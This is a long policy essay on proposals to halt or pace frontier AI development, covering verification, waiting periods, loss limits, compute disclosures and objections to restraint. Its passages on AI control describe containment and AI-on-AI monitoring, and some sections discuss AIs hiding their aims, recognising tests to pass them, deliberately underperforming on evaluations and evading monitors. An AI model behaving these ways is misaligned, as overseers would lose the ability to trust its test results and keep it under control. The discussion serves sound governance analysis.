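The two camps disagree less than their names for the plans suggest. In the online discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant suggested a compromise. Plan A calls for building many data centres while holding back improvements in method, but governments could instead restrict the supply of chips while methods improve slowly. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

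### Whether safety research needs stronger AI

The main disagreement is whether researchers should build more capable AI to learn how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think this is too risky because the first AIs as capable as people may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones might turn against their makers before solving it. The halt they propose would still allow safety research on existing models and on new ones within its limits.

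Plan A depends on the stronger AIs for alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster could do it in a few. It would be hard to know whether the AIs were honest, because an AI that understood its situation could hide its real aims until it no longer needed to, and ordinary testing might never reveal them.

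Plan A does not assume that the AIs are trustworthy at the start, so it includes measures to contain them. As Alexander describes it, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying an AI's weights out would take decades, and guards would search everyone who leaves. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the researchers' AIs did and alert humans to anything suspicious. Researchers would also deliberately create some misaligned AIs, under especially strict controls, to test whether they could break out. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before AIs reach that level.

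Carlsmith, who wants restraint to leave room for automated alignment research, sides with Plan A on this question, partly because he doubts that a halt could last for decades. He also considers an alternative from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would use the halt to raise human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade, since researchers would have to develop the techniques, wait for them to produce smarter people, and then give those people time to work.

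Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance unacceptable, so Plan A fails by their standard. Kokotajlo defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse. A halt that collapsed after eight years with little to show for it might well be worse. But if a halt could hold for thirty years, governments that chose Plan A would be taking a large risk to save time unnecessarily. The choice therefore depends on how long an agreement would last and whether people can contain AIs as able as the best human experts, neither of which is known.

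### Who decides when to resume

Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for resuming AI development open but suggest several. Alignment researchers should have had years of success in solving problems, and experts should agree that their methods will work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse, and a single project under worldwide monitoring should build superintelligence. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

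Under their draft, the United States and China must both consent to any lasting change to the limits. This protects the halt from a government that loses patience, but it also lets either country prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as expecting to be behind when development resumes.

Plan A has no single global regulator. Each country makes rules for its own companies, and everyone can see whether the companies follow them. But the two governments still have to agree on when to raise the ceiling, so either could delay this, as it could under the halt. Under Plan A they make a series of small decisions, starting within a few years, and each gives them some evidence for the next, whereas under the halt they might make one very large decision after decades, with much less experience of the systems they were about to allow.

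Another reason Carlsmith prefers repeated decisions is that he thinks advocates of restraint sometimes ask for too much certainty, such as a formal proof of safety or a nearly complete scientific consensus. Waiting has its own risks, so he would compare how much safety another year of restraint adds with its downsides. The consensus that Scher and colleagues suggest is close to the standard he warns about. They would probably answer that a mistake with superintelligence would be permanent. Carlsmith's approach also requires someone to estimate how fast the risk is falling, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

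### Judging safety without giving away secrets

Even if governments agreed on the conditions for resuming development, someone would have to judge whether a developer had met them. Carlsmith thinks this could be a serious obstacle to any such agreement.

Within one country, an aircraft maker shows its designs to a regulator, which checks them without passing them to competitors. An AI company could submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system will be safe, in the same way. But if an American company had to convince an international body whose staff included Chinese experts, those experts might need to know how the company trains its models. The American government would assume that these methods would reach Beijing at once, and China would have the same worry about its own companies' methods. The leak could also undermine the agreement, because a covert project could use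 the methods to get further with its hidden chips.

Carlsmith considers several ways out:

- **Share everything.** There would be no secrets left to leak, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage in methods, and it would not get this back if the agreement failed.
- **Approve nothing.** A pure halt avoids the problem, but it leaves no route to building advanced AI safely later.
- **Find better judges.** AI might help to check a safety case, or countries might find evaluators who are more truly neutral. Carlsmith mentions these as possibilities and has no worked-out design for either.

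A country could also impose restraint on its rivals and judge only its own systems. It would not need to show anyone its methods, but it would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

The halt mostly postpones the problem of inspectors seeing valuable secrets. While it lasts, any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who read the code should find few such secrets. The problem returns when somebody proposes to build something new. A single project under worldwide monitoring would remove the need to hide methods from a rival, but it would put the most powerful technology in the world in one place.

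Plan A proposes "total research transparency", under which the public could see roughly whatever an AI researcher at a company can see, such as training code or experimental results. Model weights and customers' data would stay private. If other countries or companies disliked something they found, they could discuss it and agree to ban it.

*total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a researcher at METR, explains the appeal of full transparency. When METR wrote a report on the risks at leading AI companies, it had to justify every question in advance by linking it to a particular danger, and it could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors,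 without seeing the blueprints. With full transparency, outsiders could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

The same researcher calls the idea "a very tall order". Companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher thinks governments will more likely have to settle for outside auditors with limited access. That would bring back Carlsmith's problem in a milder form, since both governments would still have to trust the auditors.

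Publishing everything also helps covert projects. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic feared that open research would eventually reveal a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic would place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories but keep advanced methods secret from everyone else. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and either could use it in secret. The critic's proposal would therefore protect better against terrorists and small companies than against the two governments, which are the most able to exploit such a method.

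### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They point to a 2024 understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons as existing common ground. They think the two governments could take some steps immediately, such as setting up hotlines for AI emergencies. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and it would give officials some practice in dealing with each other before harder negotiations.

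Concern about AI appears to be growing in China. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and Chinese leaders could take the danger seriously and still want to reach the technology first. But it makes it more believable that they could come to share American fears, as Plan A assumes.

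The American side may be harder to persuade, because it would give up more. Semafor's review of Plan A compared it to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5% to 20%.

Kokotajlo envisions ongoing coordination between governments, not just a signed treaty. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted and spied on each other still worked together constantly against a common danger. He now thinks the United States should begin by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

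## Slowing the leading companies by pledge and by law

The United States could slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty, as Kokotajlo suggests. A few American companies build most of the world's frontier models, and since the summer of 2026 some of their leaders and more than a thousand of their employees have asked for a slowdown. They mostly want pacing, which would let training continue. To slow development, a pledge or a law has to limit something specific that companies can measure and outsiders can check. The proposals so far would limit how soon a new model may help with research, how well a model may learn from its pretraining data, or how much compute a company may use to make its models more capable.

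### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would make it possible to slow down, but someone would still have to decide when to use them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, he had thought a slowdown made little sense. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically, and partly because a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside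 evaluators confirm this.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where antitrust law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports to China. The first is the only step a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

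In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a possible law built on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies and government pace the frontier as a whole.

The outline would also give the government power to block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

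The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers the American government four options and recommends beginning with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks the government could order this today with almost no preparation. Any improvement would break the rule, so regulators wouldn't have to measure how fast models are improving or decide how much is too much, as they would under pacing, which allows some improvement.

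### What the White House accord settles

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the companies committed to establishing standards and best practices that make their systems safer. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

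A promise to write standards leaves the companies with most of the hard decisions still to make, including what to measure, where to set the limit and what happens to a company that crosses it. Nearly two months after the accord, Altman hoped the field could agree to common limits on pretraining, and said that discussing them could further the accord's goals. Amodei was still asking for laws on evaluators and speed limits. So the accord gives the companies a forum and a general aim, but it doesn't cap capability or restrict the use of AI to build AI.

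### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's speed limit applies to the use of AI in AI research. He argues that recursive self-improvement ranges from models that write code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Banning all of it would forbid ordinary software tools, so Amodei proposes a waiting period instead. A company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models until the period had passed. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

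Waiting gives people a chance to study a model before it influences the next one. If the model has a flaw that makes it cheat on tests, for example, researchers might find the flaw before the model writes the tests for its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version on its own. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Investors do not seem to have expected either measure to cost the company much, since Parekh notes that its shares rose about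 8% in early trading on the news.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Over the same six generations, the waits that Amodei proposes to require by law would add 360 to 540 days.

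Even these totals are upper limits. Häggström assumes, generously by his own account, that no progress happens during the waits and that no overhang builds up. In practice a company can keep working with its previous model, and its researchers can collect ideas to try later with the new one. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as unaided research, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In a 14-day wait the company does 28 days' worth of unaided research with the old model, when it could have done 42 with the new one. Once the wait ends, the company can make up the missing 14 days' worth in less than five days with the new model, so at these invented speeds each wait delays it by a third of the wait's nominal length.

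A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. If a generation takes six months to develop, another two weeks hardly changes the schedule. But if only the newest model can build the next one, and building takes almost no time, the wait alone determines how many generations can be built in a year.

| Wait per model | Six waits in full | Six waits if the old model keeps two thirds of the pace | Most generations in a year if each must build the next |
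|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | 4 |

Four to six generations a year is still very fast, but people might manage at least a hasty study of each one, which nobody could do with 26 a year. Amodei's longer wait would therefore substantially limit the situation he most fears, while Anthropic's present wait would hardly limit it.

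Both the pledge and the law need careful drafting. A company could avoid the legal waiting period by training a series of models, each not "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic's own waiting period starts when training ends, but a model may already be a useful researcher before then, especially if the company keeps adding reinforcement learning for months. A rule that covered only finished models would give companies a reason to delay finishing them.

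Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, unconditionally. In a recent debate, he sides with those who want companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. In an earlier post, he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to about 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the plan's speed in the analogy from 50 km/h to 85.

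### Pretraining loss as a speed gauge

A waiting period delays each step but does not limit its size. A company could spend a year on one enormous improvement and wait 14 days before using it. To limit the size of the steps, developers need a way to measure how capable their models are becoming. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026.

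The measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has never seen. For each token, or fragment of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39. The model's score is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. OpenAI calls the same number log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2.

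Pachocki thinks this number is worth watching because he believes most other AI methods use intelligence that comes from pretraining, and a model that predicts better gives them more to use. He accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the mathematical model about 47%. A model in the range from 0.70 to 0.68 would give it about 50%.

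*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by METR's Cotra and Denain, fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The fit suggests that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one, so developers who want a limit in that range do not have long to negotiate it.

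Some of the acceleration may come from how it was measured, as the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out. OpenAI admits that its set of test text is small. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz also notes a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. But he doubts that measurement problems explain the whole pattern.

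Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" for loss and other measures. No developer would go past a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring how AI behaves. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, for instance, a company could not train a model to 0.69 before then. Developers would have to agree on the milestone as well as the limit, and the milestone may be harder to negotiate because loss is a single number and nobody has an equivalent measure of understanding.

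One advantage of a loss limit over a limit on training compute is that more efficient training methods don't loosen it. If a company finds a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute, it can train to a lower loss under a compute limit but not under a loss limit. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase called loss a much better direction than compute alone for this reason, though he was unsure it was exactly the right measure.

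### What a loss limit misses

Pachocki acknowledged that companies' loss figures are hard to compare, that loss is only distantly related to tests of particular dangers, that it doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

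The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The results appear in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
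| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit has to account for how capable further training can make a model, but Kaplan concludes that loss indicates only how capable the model must at least be.

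He also worries that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, which would be easy to do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. The model could still be highly capable in every other respect. Anyone would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. It might also be unclear whether a company was cheating, because a developer might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which would also change what the loss means.

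The last drawback Kaplan raises is that limiting only pretraining would give each company a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller pretrained models. Kaplan thinks that stage carries a greater risk of misalignment. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises a model's score, including behaviour its makers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this, and it has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Researchers are only beginning to measure the process. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and co-authors from several other organisations, offers a way to quantify which training pressures make a given trait more common. A badly designed limit could therefore move work to the less understood stage of training.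 Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) picks out a further problem from Kaplan's argument, which is that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use. He would combine these measures with Amodei's waiting period.

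The additions would catch a model like o3, but a model or its developer could deliberately underperform on a capability test, much as a developer could deliberately worsen its model's loss. The speed-up from AI is the most relevant measure for recursive self-improvement but also the least precise. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that the company could have been well below or well above a limit set at a doubling of speed.

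Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, even a simple one under which companies train no model with a lower loss for the next few months. They think reinforcement learning could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They conclude that the limit is incomplete, but believe that any working standard would make it easier to add others. They consider some of Pachocki's own worries minor. For example, a third party could solve the problem of comparing losses between companies by making one set of test text for all of them.

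Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang. While the limit holds, researchers keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies are not allowed to use at full scale. Somebody could steal these methods, or a company could leave the agreement and quickly get back close to the old trend. They therefore want to limit progress in pretraining methods too. They point out that nearly every kind of slowdown creates some overhang. A waiting period leaves a company with a capable model it has not yet put to work, and a cap on research compute leaves it with chips it could switch back to research.

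### Disclosing and capping research compute

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the inputs to AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish "verified compute allocation disclosures", which are reports on how they use their compute, checked by an independent auditor. The companies would then move compute away from capabilities research.

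The process starts with a company logging every job that runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data, and links to any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. For jobs in which a model answers requests, the log shows which model ran, how much text it handled and whether the results will be used in training. It also includes transcripts, except where the company has promised customers not to keep them.

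These logs could also help enforce a waiting period. If Anthropic used a new model to launch experiments on day three, the log entry for the model's work would point to the research jobs it had started. Dean and Larsen argue that most other restrictions also need such records, because without them a company could obey a rule on some of its chips and hide what it does on the rest.

Next the company adds up the hours its jobs used, converting them into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because chips differ in power. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include any compute that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. That covers training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and running models to help with any of these. The company also estimates how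 much of its compute is idle, for instance in new racks it has not yet switched on.

The weakest part of the scheme is its classification of research as safety or capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define crisply. Their rule would count a project that teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully as capabilities work, because it makes the model more useful as well as safer. Without this rule, a company could avoid the cap by describing much of its research as safety. But the rule also puts some alignment research under the cap, where it has to compete for compute with the capabilities work it is supposed to keep up with. Dean and Larsen care less about exactly where the line falls than about whether companies can use the exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

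The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not class as capabilities work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. If a tenth of the compute used by these exempt projects went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26%, though the chance of finding at least one would grow with each new report. These odds assume that readers would recognise a capabilities project from its description.

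Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to an estimated figure of about 6% even if companies made serious efforts to cheat, though nobody has yet built such a system. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could actually be using 21%, two fifths more than it reported. Such an audit could easily expose a company that had not slowed down at all, but it could miss one that was cheating moderately.

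The slowdown comes from the second part of the plan, which shifts compute from capabilities research to other uses, rather than from disclosure. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Safeguards against misuse and other research each rise from 4% to 11%. This should hurt a company less than a pause would, because chips that serve customers earn money.

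The blog version, by Larsen and Dean (2026), roughly estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though it recommends no single permanent level. Larsen and Dean think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to put something like Plan A or Plan S in place. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

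A cap on the share of compute used for research also loosens as the total grows. Cutting that share from 64% to 15% leaves a company with less than a quarter of its former research compute. But if the company doubled its chips every year, its research compute would return to the original amount in just over two years, before counting any improvement in methods. To hold research compute down for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount itself.

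### What evaluators inside a company can confirm

All these schemes depend on someone seeing what happens inside the companies. Public tests cannot show this, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Faisal reports that the lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve comes from a system the company had deployed only internally.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards embedded evaluations.

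Employee-like access would let evaluators confirm many of the claims that a company can now only assert. They could check the logs to see whether a new model had been kept out of capabilities research for its 14 days. They could measure a model's loss on text the company had never seen. To catch the cheating that Larsen and colleagues describe, evaluators could read the pretraining code and data, then briefly train the model further to see whether hidden abilities emerged. METR had far less access in its earlier review of the leading companies.

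Evaluators would still not see everything. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about compute missing from the company's own records, such as chips it uses through another firm, and about capabilities work under a false label. Both can happen without an outright lie, when staff under pressure to meet a target interpret the rules in their own favour. Executives might also deceive the evaluators, or a group of employees might deceive everyone, including the executives. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran its safety tests and that the model passed, but a model that can recognise a test and behave accordingly could pass without being safe.

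Evaluators also need some way to ensure that a violation has consequences. As long as their access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it, which is one reason Amodei wants a law to require it. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put their compute disclosures into the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later into financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. They expect this to change behaviour even before any audit, because a chief executive who has to answer for the figures will want to be sure they are true.

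## The case against restraint and the cost of delay

Amodei's request for a law drew strong objections from David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. Sacks thinks companies that want to slow down should just do it. Other opponents fear that restraint would help dictatorships or create a new kind of tyranny, and some doubt the danger is real. People who accept the danger still have to consider that, during any delay, people will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure.

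### Who gains from the rules

In September 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would override product liability, and questioned whether METR was independent. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) treats the companies' appeal to Washington as a bluff.

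Sacks has since called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Suppose a safety law costs every company it covers $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for an established company that brings in $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up that brings in $20 million. The established company could therefore sincerely support the law and still profit from it.

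His more specific complaint concerns a bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The draft treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model, and Sacks warned in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He puts the threshold at about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold every year, even if the frontier has moved far beyond it.

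This is a good objection to a badly set threshold, but a weaker one to restraint itself. Sacks conceded in the same post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Legislators could raise the threshold as the frontier advances or exempt small companies. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the leaders most, because it applies only to a company that has trained a significantly stronger frontier model.

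Sacks's alternative, product liability, is weakest where the potential harm is greatest. It makes companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, and from 9 December the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software. But no company can pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue if everyone dies. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion.

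His advice that the companies "agree" to stop is also hard to reconcile with his refusal of a waiver, because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Each company could still slow down alone, but that brings back the safety dilemma.

### The lead over authoritarian states

Anthropic, which asks for pacing, also makes one of the strongest arguments against careless restraint. In a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules and norms that govern it. Anthropic thinks democracies have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task now is not to squander it by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

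The fear is that an authoritarian government with much better AI than anyone else could watch its whole population, dominate other countries militarily and never lose power. Restraint could help such a government if a democracy regulated its own companies while the authoritarian country carried on, or if an international agreement gave that country time to catch up and perhaps access to the leading country's methods. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Some of them assume that permanent dictatorship could not be nearly as bad as extinction, and others that nobody could control a superintelligence anyway, so it hardly matters who builds it. He doubts that either reason justifies ignoring the problem.

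The best reply is that the loss depends on how one-sided the restraint is. An agreement that froze every country in its present position would, in principle, preserve the lead. A country restraining itself alone can also give up only part of its lead. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months in 2025. Under the earlier assumptions about research speed, six 60-day waits would delay American companies by about 120 days, or two thirds of that lead. Six 90-day waits would use up all of it. Chinese developers would probably gain less than this if they depend on American advances as heavily as Kokotajlo argues.

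So the objection is strong against a long American halt that nobody else joins, but much weaker against waits of a few weeks. It also holds only if the leader can control what it builds, because a superintelligence that escaped from an American company would not defend democracy.

### Power in few hands

Restraint requires a body with the power to block new AI systems, and opponents fear what else it might do with that power. This need not be alarming within a country, where a regulator can stop an unsafe design without controlling the industry. But there is no neutral regulator between countries, so the body that approves new systems might also build them, whether it is a single world project or a dominant state.

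Some proposals openly aim for dominance. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies gaining a clear advantage in AI. The coalition would pressure other countries with "robust military superiority" and offer them a share in AI's benefits to bring them into its order. Carlsmith counts restraint enforced this way among his main worries, even when the country or coalition in charge is democratic. He also points out that making sure nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms would require surveillance that is itself frightening.

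A weaker rule can also concentrate power. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) says a pause could go wrong if it exempted national security. Development would then move from companies into the military, where there is less public oversight, more emphasis on destructive uses and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup.

Defenders of restraint can answer that racing also concentrates power. If one company or government reaches superintelligence first, it may not need anyone else's permission to act. A slower pace gives legislatures, courts and other countries time to adapt. Even a government that does not fear misaligned AI might join an agreement to prevent a rival from gaining military supremacy. The agreement could also divide oversight among independent bodies, require them to publish their decisions, and include an expiry date.

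These safeguards would help, but an expiry date that protects people from tyranny also limits how long the restraint can last. The objection is most serious for a single world project and for bans on research, because they need the most intrusive enforcement. It hardly applies to a company that voluntarily slows down and gives up some of its lead.

### Doubts about the danger

Some opponents of restraint think there is little danger to guard against. Sacks has suggested that fears of AI harming people are overblown, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him saying "I think this is becoming a panic".

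The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a technical reason for doubt. He believes machines can eventually match human intelligence, but that making language models larger won't achieve this. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs a world model to predict the consequences of its actions and plan accordingly. In his view, predicting text teaches a machine too little about the world to do this.

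LeCun has also argued that errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers, it has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 tokens without an error. A system that unreliable could not carry out months of research, let alone redesign itself. Other sceptics accept that AI will keep improving but expect slow experiments, scarce chips and diminishing returns to make progress gradual. The NeurIPS study that Salvaggio described gives them some support, because its agents kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

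The evidence from 2026 is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of this view. Language models now write most of Anthropic's code and have produced important new results in mathematics, and both tasks require long chains of correct steps. The models succeed partly because they can notice and correct their mistakes, which LeCun's calculation assumes they can't do. A sceptic could reply that code and mathematics are unusually easy to check, but much AI research is easy to check too, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss.

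The weaker version, that progress will speed up without causing an intelligence explosion, may well be right. Restraint would then be less urgent but still necessary, because AI can do serious damage without such an explosion. Carlsmith suggests asking sceptics what evidence would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint. Somebody who thinks the danger unlikely could reasonably oppose slowing down today and still want governments to be able to slow AI development later.

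### What builds up during a pause

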